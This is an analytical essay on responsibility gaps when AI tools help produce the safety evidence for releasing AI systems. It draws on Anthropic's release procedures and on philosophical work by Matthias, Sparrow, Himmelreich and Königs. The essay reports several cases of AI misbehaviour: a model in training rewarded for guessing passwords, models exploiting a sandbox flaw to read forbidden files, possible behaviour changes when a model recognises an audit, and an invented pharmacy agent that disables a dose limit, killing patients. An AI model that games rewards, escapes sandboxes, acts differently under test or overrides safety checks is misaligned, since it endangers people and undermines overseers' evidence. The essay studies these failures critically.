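# Responsibility gaps and the problem of many hands when AI tools supply the evidence for releasing an AI system

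## How AI tools enter the decision to release an AI system

A deployment approval is the decision to release an AI system or put it to use. The companies that build the most advanced systems make this decision after their staff test whether the system could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer networks, or take harmful actions that nobody asked for. The staff now hand parts of this work to AI tools, which write test code, run tests, grade the results and check the reports. If a company approves a system based on such tests and the system then causes serious harm, it is not obvious that anyone deserves the blame.

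A release that rests partly on the work of AI tools may raise two problems from moral and political philosophy at once. A responsibility gap occurs when a harm seems to call for someone to be responsible, but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. Roughly, this means that no one had enough control over what happened, or that no one knew or should have known enough about it. The term comes from debates about machines that learn, whose makers cannot fully predict what they will do. The problem of many hands is older and can arise without machines. It is the difficulty of holding any individual responsible for what many people together brought about, as when a ministry or a company does damage through dozens of small contributions.

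In this report, the approval chain is the people, teams and AI tools whose work leads to a deployment approval. The approver is the person with authority to make the final decision. Safety evidence is the test results, analyses and reports that the rest of the chain provides to show that a release is acceptably safe.

### The release of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic, an American AI company, released the language model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The company has brought out stronger models since, but this release is a good one to follow, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model includes an account of who did what. (A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results.)

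Anthropic's Bio and Cyber teams and a new team called Takeoff Intel tested the model for particular dangerous capabilities and summarised their findings in a report. Another team, Alignment Stress Testing, independently reviewed and criticised the report. The report and the criticism went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy. Before the final decision, Anthropic also consulted outside experts on the results. Takeoff Intel issued a last version of the report, and Alignment Stress Testing commented on it.

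Strictly speaking, the two approvers decided which AI Safety Level the model required, meaning the standard of security and misuse protection it had to meet. They chose level 3, and Anthropic released the model under that standard.

The evidence came from automated tests, trials that measured how much the model helped people with dangerous tasks, attempts by outside experts to provoke bad behaviour (red teaming), and third-party assessments. The testers examined several snapshots of the model from different points in its training. When the snapshots' scores differed, the testers used the highest one as a cautious choice.

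Test scores alone were not enough to assess the risks of Opus 4.6. One of Anthropic's thresholds was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had benchmark scores roughly high enough that Anthropic could no longer easily rule this out, so the company relied mainly on its staff's impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks, and on a survey of 16 employees. None believed that the model could do the whole job with current or near-future tooling, although some thought it might already be close with powerful enough scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools). In one automated test, an experimental scaffold had more than doubled the standard scaffold's result. In tests related to biological weapons, experts who worked with Opus 4.6 scored slightly lower than those who worked with its predecessor,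 and their plans still contained critical errors, but Anthropic called its conclusion less clear than it would have liked. The company had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, and the model had become too capable for the existing tests, scoring nearly 100% on one of them.

An approver in this position weighs a report, a criticism of the report and some colleagues' impressions. The approver still has to make a decision and answer for it, but that decision depends on work the approver will mostly never see.

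### The current procedure

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 under an older version of its safety policy and rewrote the policy later the same month. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, no longer ties future models to fixed lists of controls, which the company had found too rigid. Anthropic now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk from its systems.

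Internal experts assess the risks and draft the central document, the Risk Report. Other staff then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company will usually also ask trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They then share the decision, the report and the internal comments with the board of directors and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses members of the board.

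The two officers cannot decide alone if a major part of Anthropic's case for going ahead is that its systems add little to the risk that other companies' systems pose anyway. The board and the Trust must then both explicitly approve the report.

The company publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all its public models, rather than with each release. When it releases a new model, it publishes a system card explaining how the model changes the latest overall assessment. If the model is significantly more capable, the company must publish a separate risk analysis. An approver may therefore approve a new model based partly on reasoning that colleagues wrote for older ones.

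Under this policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions, interprets unclear parts of the policy, oversees the resources for carrying it out, and receives reports of violations. Staff can report anonymously and can choose another recipient. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient sits on the board. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only when a report covers a model above its automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information, though the Trust can ask for a review at any time. About once a year, an outside party also checks whether the company followed its main procedures. That check expressly excludes the quality of the decisions, so a company could pass it after releasing a dangerous system.

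OpenAI and Google DeepMind divide the work in broadly similar ways but differ in who signs off. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework call for a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) once a model reaches a critical capability level. Internal governance bodies judge the safety case, whereas Anthropic designates two specific office-holders.

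### Where AI tools do the work

In the plainest example, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the infrastructure that was testing it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. A model with bad aims could in principle use this role to distort the measurement of its own capabilities. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, because it believed its current training methods were unlikely to produce models with coherent dangerous goals and its staff had found no evidence of such goals in this model. The second reason is weaker than it looks, since some of the evidence behind it may have passed through the same infrastructure.

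Both reasons also address only sabotage, but an AI tool can write a bug without having any aims. Anthropic came closer to addressing this risk when it added that, with development schedules remaining tight, teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

By September, AI tools were also reading much of the test material. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model under two names, with Mythos having looser safeguards for vetted users. For the alignment section (on whether the model behaves as its developers and users intend), experts read hundreds of transcripts by hand. Anthropic generated tens of thousands of transcripts for its targeted tests and used models extensively to help review the material. For one measurement, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether the new model's training transcripts contained unprompted reasoning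 about a grader.

AI tools used to check AI systems have already missed problems. While a new Anthropic model was being trained to operate a computer, some of its practice tasks opened on a login screen but supplied no login details, which rewarded the model for guessing passwords. Anthropic had checked the tasks beforehand by running older models on them, but those models were too weak to find some of the tricks that the new one found. People caught the problem when they reviewed the training run manually. After a fuller audit, the company flagged about half of its computer-use environments because they rewarded cheating or left openings for it. These were training tasks, not release tests, but here too a clean result from an AI tool was accepted in place of a closer inspection.

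Errors in test settings have also got into release evidence without an AI tool causing them. Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for Anthropic, found that it had mislabelled some runs in earlier system cards as done without extended reasoning, when the models had used it. A default setting had changed for the newest models, and the test set-up had not specified whether to use extended reasoning. Gray Swan corrected the error, but only after the wrong labels had been through whatever review those cards received.

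Anthropic has also tried using an AI tool as a reviewer. Its staff gave Claude Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment assessment of its successor, Mythos 5.1. They also gave it access to many of the company's internal chat channels, which held the vast majority of the discussion behind the assessment, and let it use additional AI agents to search them. They asked whether the draft misrepresented anything important or left out serious concerns, and requested a short opinion suitable for publication.

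The text that Mythos 5 produced describes the draft as "an accurate and unusually candid summary" and states that the figures the model spot-checked matched the underlying data. Its reservations were about the selection of material. Anthropic's staff had internally grouped one incident from outside testing with two others, which the card covered only in aggregate. The draft omitted a borderline audit result on sensitive content, and its list of blind spots left out some gaps that staff had identified, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours.

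Anthropic printed the review and agreed with its broad conclusions. It replied that it needed permission from third parties to describe the other two incidents, and that it considered neither as concerning as the one in the card. It said it had left out the borderline result because it was within noise. On the blind spots, it said the main internal discussion had been about behaviours too rare for any feasible number of tests to characterise well, which it regards as a general limit of behavioural testing. An earlier Anthropic system card has a section with the same title, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August has a similar one.

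This seems a useful check, and a narrow one. Mythos 5 compared a draft with what the company's staff had said and recorded. A comparison like that can expose a company that knows about a problem and keeps quiet. It has little chance of exposing a problem that nobody has noticed, because the problem is then missing from the draft and from the record alike. (Whether AI reviewers also tend to share the errors of the tools they check is a further worry.)

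Outside evaluators did better on at least one such problem. An Anthropic partner was testing Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, but the model could send code to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model used a flaw in this setup to read files it should not have been able to access. The partner then searched its older results and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same evaluation. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity because the models had not hidden anything or altered anything outside the test. But it acknowledged that outside evaluators, not its own alignment tests, had caught both this case and some more serious incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Because of the cybersecurity incidents, it had already raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low".

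Anthropic's next system card, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, again included automated judgements in its evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes one part of the card. An investigator with tools for examining a model's internal states goes through each audit transcript, and a judge, which cheema takes to be a model, scores it from 1 to 10. In 43% of the transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, the score was high enough to connect the model's recognition of a test with a specific choice it made. According to cheema, the card lacks an estimate of how that recognition changes the model's behaviour. Someone deciding whether to approve the release would want this estimate, because a clean audit is weaker evidence if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

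The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, has a different complaint about the same card. He thinks that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by feel, or as "a function of vibes". Most of the time, he adds, the decisions come out well. He disputes the one on automated research, because the evaluation group METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. (Anthropic's own threshold refers to a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which is not quite the same quantity.)

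If he is right, that is not all bad for responsibility, because when a decision depends on a judgement call, someone can be asked for their reasons. Responsibility is harder to assign when the judgement was sensible but the evidence behind it was wrong.

### What "responsible" can mean

In its policy, Anthropic anticipates a time when AI systems may be "responsible for much of the research and analysis that underpins risk assessment". It recommends that developers then hold their evidence to very high standards and consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated it. Under the same policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer is "responsible for the implementation of this policy". "Responsible" means something different in each passage, and it has at least three other meanings. In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a sea captain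 to distinguish several of these meanings.

Causal responsibility means having brought something about. A storm or a line of code can be causally responsible for a shipwreck, but causing something does not by itself imply blame. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. A captain is responsible for the ship's safety on every voyage, even when nothing goes wrong.

Someone is blameworthy if they deserve blame for a wrong, given what they controlled and what they knew or should have known. A captain who drinks on watch and runs aground is clearly blameworthy. Being answerable is weaker, and means that others may properly ask someone for the reasons behind a decision, whether or not that person deserves blame. A captain who took a defensible route but still lost the ship owes the owners and the families an explanation, which may be a good one.

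Finally, legal liability is exposure to punishment or to a duty to pay compensation. It often follows blame but doesn't require it. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. Some laws also require firms to assign the role of responsible person before any harm occurs.

Blameworthiness is the most demanding of these, apart from some kinds of criminal liability. Philosophers have usually attached two conditions to it, both of which go back to Aristotle, who treated force and ignorance as the two things that make an act involuntary. The control condition requires that the person had enough influence over what happened. A captain doesn't meet it if a hurricane drives the ship onto the rocks despite everything the crew can do. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what they were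 doing and risking. A captain who hits a reef missing from a reputable publisher's chart seems not to meet this condition if they had no reason to doubt the chart. If other ships had been reporting a reef there for months, the captain probably does meet it, because they ought to have known.

"Enough" and "should have" are vague, so people who agree on every fact of a case can still disagree about whether someone meets the conditions. The other senses of responsibility require less. A person can cause a harm without knowing it, hold a role before anyone acts, and be legally liable without being at fault. A person may also be answerable for a decision just because it was theirs to make. The claim that a harm has left a responsibility gap therefore depends on which kind of responsibility is thought to be missing, and people who make the claim usually mean blame.

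### An invented approval chain

The running example is an invented case in which a company has built an AI agent to process routine orders in hospital pharmacies. Before releasing it, staff want to know whether the agent will stop and ask a person when a safety check blocks a task, or find a way around the check. They plan 2,000 simulated trials.

An AI tool writes the code that runs and scores the trials, and the code mistakenly counts a trial with no recording as a pass. When the agent disables a safety check, it also happens to cut off the recording of that trial. The agent disables the check in 58 trials, but the score sheet shows 2,000 passes.

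The engineer in charge of the test reads the code, which is several hundred lines long, with two days left before her deadline. The code gives the right answers on the handful of examples she tries, and she accepts it without fully understanding the part that deals with missing recordings.

Her team reports no violations in 2,000 trials. A separate review team questions whether the simulated pharmacy is realistic enough, gets some of the wording changed, and confirms that the figures in the report match the score sheet. An AI reviewer compares the draft with the team's messages and the stored scores, then writes a favourable opinion, calling the report accurate. The report is accurate in that it matches the score sheet, but nobody looks at the recordings.

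The approver reads the report and both reviews, asks some questions, gets reasonable answers and signs. Two months later, at a hospital that bought the agent, a dose limit blocks a batch of orders. The agent switches the limit off and completes the batch, and three patients die of overdoses.

The AI tool had no hidden aim, and no one in the chain meant any harm. Anyone who counted the recordings would have found 1,942.

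## Whether learning machines leave harms for which no one is responsible

If a pharmacist switched off a dose limit to finish a batch of orders and three patients died, most people would blame the pharmacist. In the running example, an AI agent did this. Blaming the agent seems pointless, and the people who built, tested and released it neither wanted it to do this nor knew that it would. Philosophers have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether anyone is responsible for harms like this.

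### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias named the problem in his 2004 article *The responsibility gap*. He starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. If a machine works as its manufacturer specified, the operator is responsible for the results, because the operator knew what to expect. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Sometimes nobody is responsible. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, using radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Society treats this as an accident and shares the cost.

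Matthias thinks that responsibility follows control in all these cases, and that learning machines take control away from everyone. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and choosing between alternatives in the light of them, so no one controls behaviour that they cannot predict.
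3. The makers and operators of learning machines cannot, even in principle, predict what the machines will do.
4. Therefore neither the makers nor the operators are responsible for what the machines do, and no other person is either.

Most of the article supports the third premise. The author of a traditional program writes every line, and anyone can read and correct it. A neural network is a large table of numerical weights, and people can find out what it has learned only by testing it on inputs and observing the outputs. A machine that keeps learning in use is a harder problem, because it changes after testing and has to make mistakes to improve. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift system that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping and then runs into a child. He doesn't think supervision solves the problem, because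 some machines act too fast for a person to intervene, and others, such as a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, are useful because no expert is available.

An AI model whose weights stay fixed after release fits this picture less well than the lift does. But it is still a neural network, so Matthias's point about test inputs applies to it. People can't tell what it will do by inspecting it, so they have to rely on tests.

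The second premise is more doubtful, because it doesn't specify how detailed a prediction has to be. A drug company may know that its drug will kill about one patient in 10,000 without knowing which one, and nobody thinks this frees the company from responsibility for selling it. Matthias considers statistical prediction only in a footnote. He replies that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors, and so doesn't help settle who is responsible. This seems too quick, because nobody has a guarantee about ordinary machines either.

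### Sparrow's argument by elimination

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. It has not malfunctioned or mistaken the soldiers for someone else. Sparrow then considers who could be tried for the war crime and rejects each candidate.

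The programmers are at fault if they were negligent, but they may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case the buyers took on that risk. The more a system learns from experience, the more it can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares the programmers to the parents of grown-up children.

The commanding officer looks like a better candidate for responsibility. Artillery shells sometimes land off target, and an officer who orders the guns to fire accepts that risk and is responsible if the wrong people die. Sparrow agrees that the same may apply to an autonomous weapon if its autonomy means only that it is unpredictable. But he thinks a weapon that chooses its own targets is different, because the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them. Blaming the officer would then mean blaming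 a person for decisions they did not control.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. In Sparrow's view, someone can be held responsible only if they could be punished, and punished only if they could suffer. The machine's suffering would have to be real enough that people who had punished an innocent machine would feel they had seriously wronged it. No existing or planned weapon comes close to meeting this condition.

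Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control and too young to be held responsible. He also holds that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. Armies that deploy such weapons are therefore unfair either to the victims, whose deaths no one answers for, or to an officer who is blamed without having had control.

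Sparrow's concession about artillery weakens Matthias's argument. If an officer is still responsible when a weapon is merely unpredictable, then the third premise can be true and the conclusion false. The case for a gap would have to rest on the machine making choices in a sense that displaces the officer's own, and Sparrow admits that this sense must remain "somewhat mysterious". Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers doesn't obviously help him either. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on AI, uses the same comparison for the opposite purpose, arguing that if a child soldier kills civilians, most people would hold the officer who armed the child responsible.

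Some critics dispute the last step, about the machine. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the claim that punishing a machine makes no sense. Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He treats responsibility as a flexible set of practices that people can extend to machines. People can sanction machines and correct the bad patterns they have learned, much as people do with one another.

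Tigard is plainly right that people can and do correct machines. But the company in the running example would retrain its agent whether or not anyone thought the agent responsible, and the patients' families would be unlikely to accept the retraining as an answer to who had wronged them. Tigard makes a good case that people can respond to machines in ways that resemble holding someone responsible, but a weaker case that these responses amount to blame in the sense that interested Matthias and Sparrow, which requires someone who deserves it.

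In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Marcus Schulzke objects to Sparrow's method of ruling out candidates for responsibility one at a time. A military hierarchy spreads responsibility along a chain of command, so several people may deserve some of the blame even if no one deserves all of it.

### The choice to release the machine

Sparrow's officer chose to send the aircraft but not which target it attacked. Similarly, an approver can't control what an agent does in a particular hospital on a particular day, but can decide whether it is used in hospitals at all. Many critics of the responsibility gap think that making this kind of decision is enough to make someone responsible for the resulting harm.

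In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich starts with a strict definition of control. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if they can give an order that would lead to it in every relevantly similar situation, and it would not occur in any of those situations without the order. Suppose a commander tells an autonomous weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. By this definition, the commander does not control whether it bombs one particular convoy, because in a similar situation it might have picked another target or none. But the commander does control whether there is a mission on which it may bomb something. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome, and says that the commander controls the risk of harm even without controlling the harm.

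To show that such control is enough, Himmelreich imagines a killer who operates a machine that randomly kills one of two victims. The killer can't control which one dies, but no one would excuse him for that reason. Because the killer has bad intentions and the commander may not, Himmelreich adds a mountain rescue leader who orders a dangerous attempt to save an injured climber. The attempt fails, and the climber and a ranger die. The leader has to explain the decision, and perhaps apologise, even if it was a good one. Whether the leader also deserves blame depends on the evidence they had, the duties of their role, and whether they were negligent or reckless. Himmelreich therefore argues that the person who takes the risk is answerable, but leaves open when they are blameworthy.

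He describes the probabilistic outcome as some target being bombed or no target being bombed. One could object that this is almost empty, since it covers everything that could happen once the weapon is in the air, so control over the outcome is just control over the launch. But that may be all he needs, if the wrong that people might commit with an unpredictable weapon is to launch it when the risk is too high.

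The 2025 handbook chapter describes a driver who knows that they have epilepsy, has a seizure while driving and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver has no control over the car at the moment of the crash, but they are still responsible because they knew about the risk and chose to drive. On this view, a person can be responsible without control at the time of the harm, provided that they had control earlier and could foresee the kind of harm that might follow. If the harm was unforeseeable, the chapter allows that there may be a responsibility gap.

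Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges those who believe in such gaps to specify when they arise. He describes an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate what could go wrong, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted its movements, but she is clearly to blame. Anyone who believes in responsibility gaps must therefore accept what Königs calls a plausibility constraint, that no gap arises when the harm results from carelessness or malice. They must then describe the remaining cases, in which people behaved well enough to escape blame but would have been to blame if the machine had been an ordinary one. Königs doesn't deny that such cases exist, but he says nobody has properly specified them.

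Matthias foresaw part of this. In one footnote, he accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without warning buyers of the dangers, but he calls this a different point and adds that no safer system may exist. In another, about the cancer program, he suggests that society as a whole has decided to accept a risky technology for its benefits. Neither reply helps much with a deployment approval. Himmelreich limits his claim to commanders who could have kept the weapon on the ground, and a company can nearly always withhold a product. A particular approver, not society as a whole, decided to put the agent into hospital pharmacies.

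A better reply is that being responsible for a risk may not make someone responsible for the harm that results. Suppose two companies release equally well-tested agents, and one agent kills three patients while the other, by luck, kills no one. If approvers are responsible only for the risks they take, the approvers at both companies are equally responsible, and nobody is responsible for the deaths themselves. Himmelreich accepts something close to this. He thinks that people who call the commander responsible for a bombing are right that the commander must answer for something, but that it is the risk the commander must answer for. Other philosophers, in a dispute much older than AI, hold that results can make a person more blameworthy even when they are a matter of luck.

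The reply is most persuasive when the risk was reasonable. Then the approver took a controlled risk and still deserves no blame. One might just call the result an accident. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller have argued along these lines, pointing out that bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took proper care, and that society accepts this if engineers have kept the risk low enough. But an agent that overrides a dose limit does not look much like a collapsing bridge. Himmelreich's own definition of a responsibility gap includes the condition that a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible for it. The pharmacy agent seems to meet this condition, and a bridge doesn't. (Königs finds the condition unclear, since whether the imagined human would be responsible depends on details that the definition leaves out.)

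Matthias's conclusion is therefore wrong as a general claim. A machine's unpredictability doesn't free everyone from responsibility, because someone usually chose to release it and rely on it. There may still be gaps in a narrower class of cases, where people took a reasonable risk with proper care and the machine then did something that would have been a serious wrong if a person had done it.

### Two unpredictable machines

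In the running example, nobody could fully predict the behaviour of either the pharmacy agent or the AI tool that wrote the code for scoring the agent's trials.

Taken alone, the agent is an easy case for the critics. No one could have known which batch of orders it would mishandle, but the staff had foreseen this type of failure and designed 2,000 trials to look for it. Releasing the agent untested would have been careless, like the engineer's conduct in Königs's case, and signing after seeing 58 violations on the score sheet would have been reckless. In fact, the approver asked for evidence and received a clean result.

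Matthias's argument applies less well to the tool. The tool may be as opaque as the agent, but it produced several hundred lines of ordinary code that a person can read. Matthias did worry about software that writes software, because it puts a layer of machine-generated code between programmers and their product. Here, however, people could inspect that code or bypass it by counting the recordings. No one could have predicted the tool's mistake, but people didn't need to predict it to catch it in the finished work.

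Even so, the mistake weakens the reply that the approver knowingly took a risk. Himmelreich has to show that commanders know enough to be responsible. He argues that they do because everyone knows machines can go wrong, and because armed forces test their weapons and tell commanders how likely a malfunction is. The approver also knows that machines can go wrong, but this knowledge is very general. The second reason does not hold for the approver, because the test itself went wrong.

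The real risk was much higher than the apparent one. If 2,000 properly scored trials show no violations, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.15% (a common rule of thumb divides 3 by the number of trials). The agent disabled the check in 58 of the 2,000 trials, or 2.9%, which is about 19 times that limit. If a hospital's safety checks block 1,000 tasks a year and the trials were realistic, the approver would have been accepting at most one or two overridden checks a year, while patients faced about 29.

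A larger test would not have helped. If *p* is the chance that the agent disables a check, and *q* is the chance that the scoring code counts a disabled check as a pass, the score sheet shows violations at a rate of *p* × (1 − *q*). In the example *q* is 1, because disabling the check also cut off the recording. The sheet would have shown 2,000 passes even if the agent had disabled the check every time.

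An approver could have allowed for this. Suppose they start with a 10% suspicion that the agent overrides checks at the 2.9% rate, and otherwise believe it never does. Suppose they also allow an independent 1% chance that the scoring would miss these overrides. After 2,000 passes, their suspicion should fall to about 0.1%. It should stay there after 20,000 passes, because almost all of the remaining doubt is about the scoring. If the chance of faulty scoring is 10%, the remaining suspicion is about 1%. These figures are invented, but they show that once the test results looked perfect, most of the risk the approver was taking was that the evidence was wrong, and the report gave no indication of the size of that risk.

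Philosophers on both sides of the debate recognize that relying on a machine's information can change what a person is responsible for. Sparrow thinks his problem returns when a human makes the final decision but depends on information from an AI system. His example is a fighter pilot whose computer interprets the radar data and marks aircraft as friend or foe. The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, which argues against a general gap, describes a soldier who orders a drone to fire on a man after a manufacturing defect causes it to misidentify him as a terror suspect. The chapter argues that the soldier is still responsible, but that most people would probably think him less responsible than if he had shot the man with a pistol.

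A change to the epilepsy case gives the same result. Suppose the driver had a thorough examination before driving, and a faulty instrument led the clinic to tell them that a seizure was extremely unlikely. The driver still knew that they had epilepsy and still chose to drive, but they deserve much less blame than a driver who ignored a warning.

The critics can answer that relying on the tool was also a choice. Software developers know that AI tools, like people, make mistakes in code. Whoever accepted the scoring code without understanding it took a risk that was under their control, so the argument about release also applies to the evidence. This is a good answer, but it may apply to the engineer who accepted the code rather than to the approver. If the report did not mention that an AI tool had written the code, the approver had no particular reason to think about that risk. The approver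 knowingly accepted only the risk from the agent, and their estimate of that risk was wrong.

Evidence about one tool may come from another tool, and evidence about that tool from a third, but this need not prevent the approver from knowing enough. In practice the series can stop quite soon, because someone only has to compare the results with something simple enough to check by hand, such as the number of recordings.

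The second machine therefore weakens the reply but does not defeat it. The approver is still answerable for the release and for relying on the evidence. Their blameworthiness is less certain, because the risk they accepted looked far smaller than it was. It now depends on whether they should have known that the risk was larger.

Whether to call this a responsibility gap depends partly on the definition. Königs means cases in which no one bears any responsibility, and the example is probably not one of them. The survey article *Responsibility Gaps* uses the term more broadly, for a mismatch between how much responsibility there is according to the leading theories and how much people strongly feel there should be. By that definition, there may be a gap even if the engineer and the approver each bear some responsibility, because their shares seem too small for three deaths.

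*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) goes further, arguing that the concept is defective and proposing to replace it with two more precise ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. Separating knowledge from control does help in the running example. The approver had plenty of control, since refusing to sign would have kept the agent out of every hospital, but they lacked knowledge. Matthias's second premise conflates the two by treating a failure of prediction as a loss of control.

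### Four kinds of gap

So far "responsible" has mostly meant blameworthy. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think the debate has concentrated too much on blame and on machines that learn. They distinguish four gaps, which they trace to organisations, laws and professional habits as well as to technology.

A culpability gap arises when AI gives people legitimate excuses, so that no one deserves blame for a wrong. Matthias and Sparrow were writing about this kind of gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that large bureaucracies can produce it without learning machines, and that AI makes it worse by adding contributors and making the system harder to understand. Their example is an automated car crash that was avoidable, although no individual could have predicted or prevented it. A complete culpability gap is doubtful in the pharmacy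 case. The engineer and the reviewers may have had excuses, such as her deadline, but it is not obvious that these were good enough.

A moral accountability gap arises when people are answerable for what they did but can't explain it. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system, for example, may be unable to tell a patient why she reached her diagnosis. This gap clearly arises in the approval chain. The engineer could not have explained why a trial without a recording counted as a pass. The approver could say why they signed, but would soon have to cite figures they couldn't explain. Investigators can supply some of the missing explanation later by reading the code, but they may find it much harder to discover why the agent switched off the limit.

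The third gap, in public accountability, affects officials, who must explain their decisions to a public forum such as a parliament or a court. When public bodies adopt AI systems, discretion moves from officials to programmers and data analysts, often in private companies that won't disclose how their systems work. The approver is not an official, so this gap doesn't strictly apply to the approval, but it could easily arise at the hospital if the hospital is public. Its managers would have to explain to patients and inspectors why they trusted the agent, and they may have only a summary of the company's own tests to offer.

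The last gap is in active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals, and it arises before anything has gone wrong. Engineers and managers may not recognise this duty, or may recognise it but lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. The paper illustrates the first failure with an IT manager who sincerely believes that minimising the harmful effects of her products isn't her job. It illustrates the second with soldiers who know the law but lack the training to use a new weapon lawfully, or can't resist pressure from their superiors.

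Both failures appear in the running example. The engineer presumably knew that she ought to understand the scoring code, but she had only two days left. The review team checked that the report matched the score sheet and seems to have thought that its duty ended there. Of the four gaps, this one contributed most to the deaths. It is also the easiest to overlook after an accident, when people are looking for someone to blame.

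Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists", for treating the gap as new and intractable, and call Simpson and Müller "deflationists", for treating it as neither new nor a problem. They agree with the deflationists that some culpability gaps are acceptable. Their complaint is that comparing AI to bridges assumes what is in dispute. Engineers have settled standards of reasonable care for bridges, and it is unclear how far anyone can set such standards for AI. The same holds for test code that AI tools write, and so even a fair-minded judge might struggle to decide how much of that code the engineer ought to have understood. (Their own proposal is to design systems for meaningful human control.)

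### Whether a gap would matter

Königs doubts that it would be so bad if some harms did leave no one blameworthy. The usual worry is that people who can't be blamed, sued or punished will stop being careful. Königs replies that, under his plausibility constraint, responsibility gaps never cover carelessness. Careless people can therefore still be blamed and punished, so everyone still has a reason to take care. He also thinks it may be fair to make people pay for damage that was not their fault.

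This answers the question about justice, but it answers the question about incentives only if people can recognise carelessness. In the running example, each person can point to something reasonable that they did. If no one can say what proper care would have been, the threat of blame will not make the people in the next approval chain more careful.

Königs also rejects Sparrow's claim that it is disrespectful to kill people when no one is responsible for their deaths. He says we can show respect in other ways, such as building monuments or observing a minute's silence, and that saving even one life matters more than sending the right message. He may be right about soldiers, but the families of the three patients would probably want an explanation more than a monument. They could get an explanation even if nobody was to blame, as long as someone remained answerable.

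In a 2016 article, the legal philosopher John Danaher described a different danger, which he called the retribution gap. When people suffer a serious wrong, many of them want to see someone punished, but if a robot caused the harm, they may find no one who deserves it. Danaher thinks this gap can exist even when someone was negligent because, unlike most participants in the debate, he doesn't think negligence alone justifies retributive blame. He worried that people would look for scapegoats, or would lose trust in a legal system that punished no one. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) then considered legal doctrines for cases in which one person directs another's acts, which might identify a responsible human where Sparrow had found none.

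Königs replies that courts can still punish careless people to deter others, and that this may also satisfy the public. Apart from that, he sees no reason to cater to the desire for retribution. But even an unjustified desire can cause trouble. In the pharmacy case, angry relatives and journalists would soon find the engineer, who is the only person known to have accepted the faulty code. She may well deserve some blame, but she is likely to get more than her share because her mistake is easier to describe than the others.

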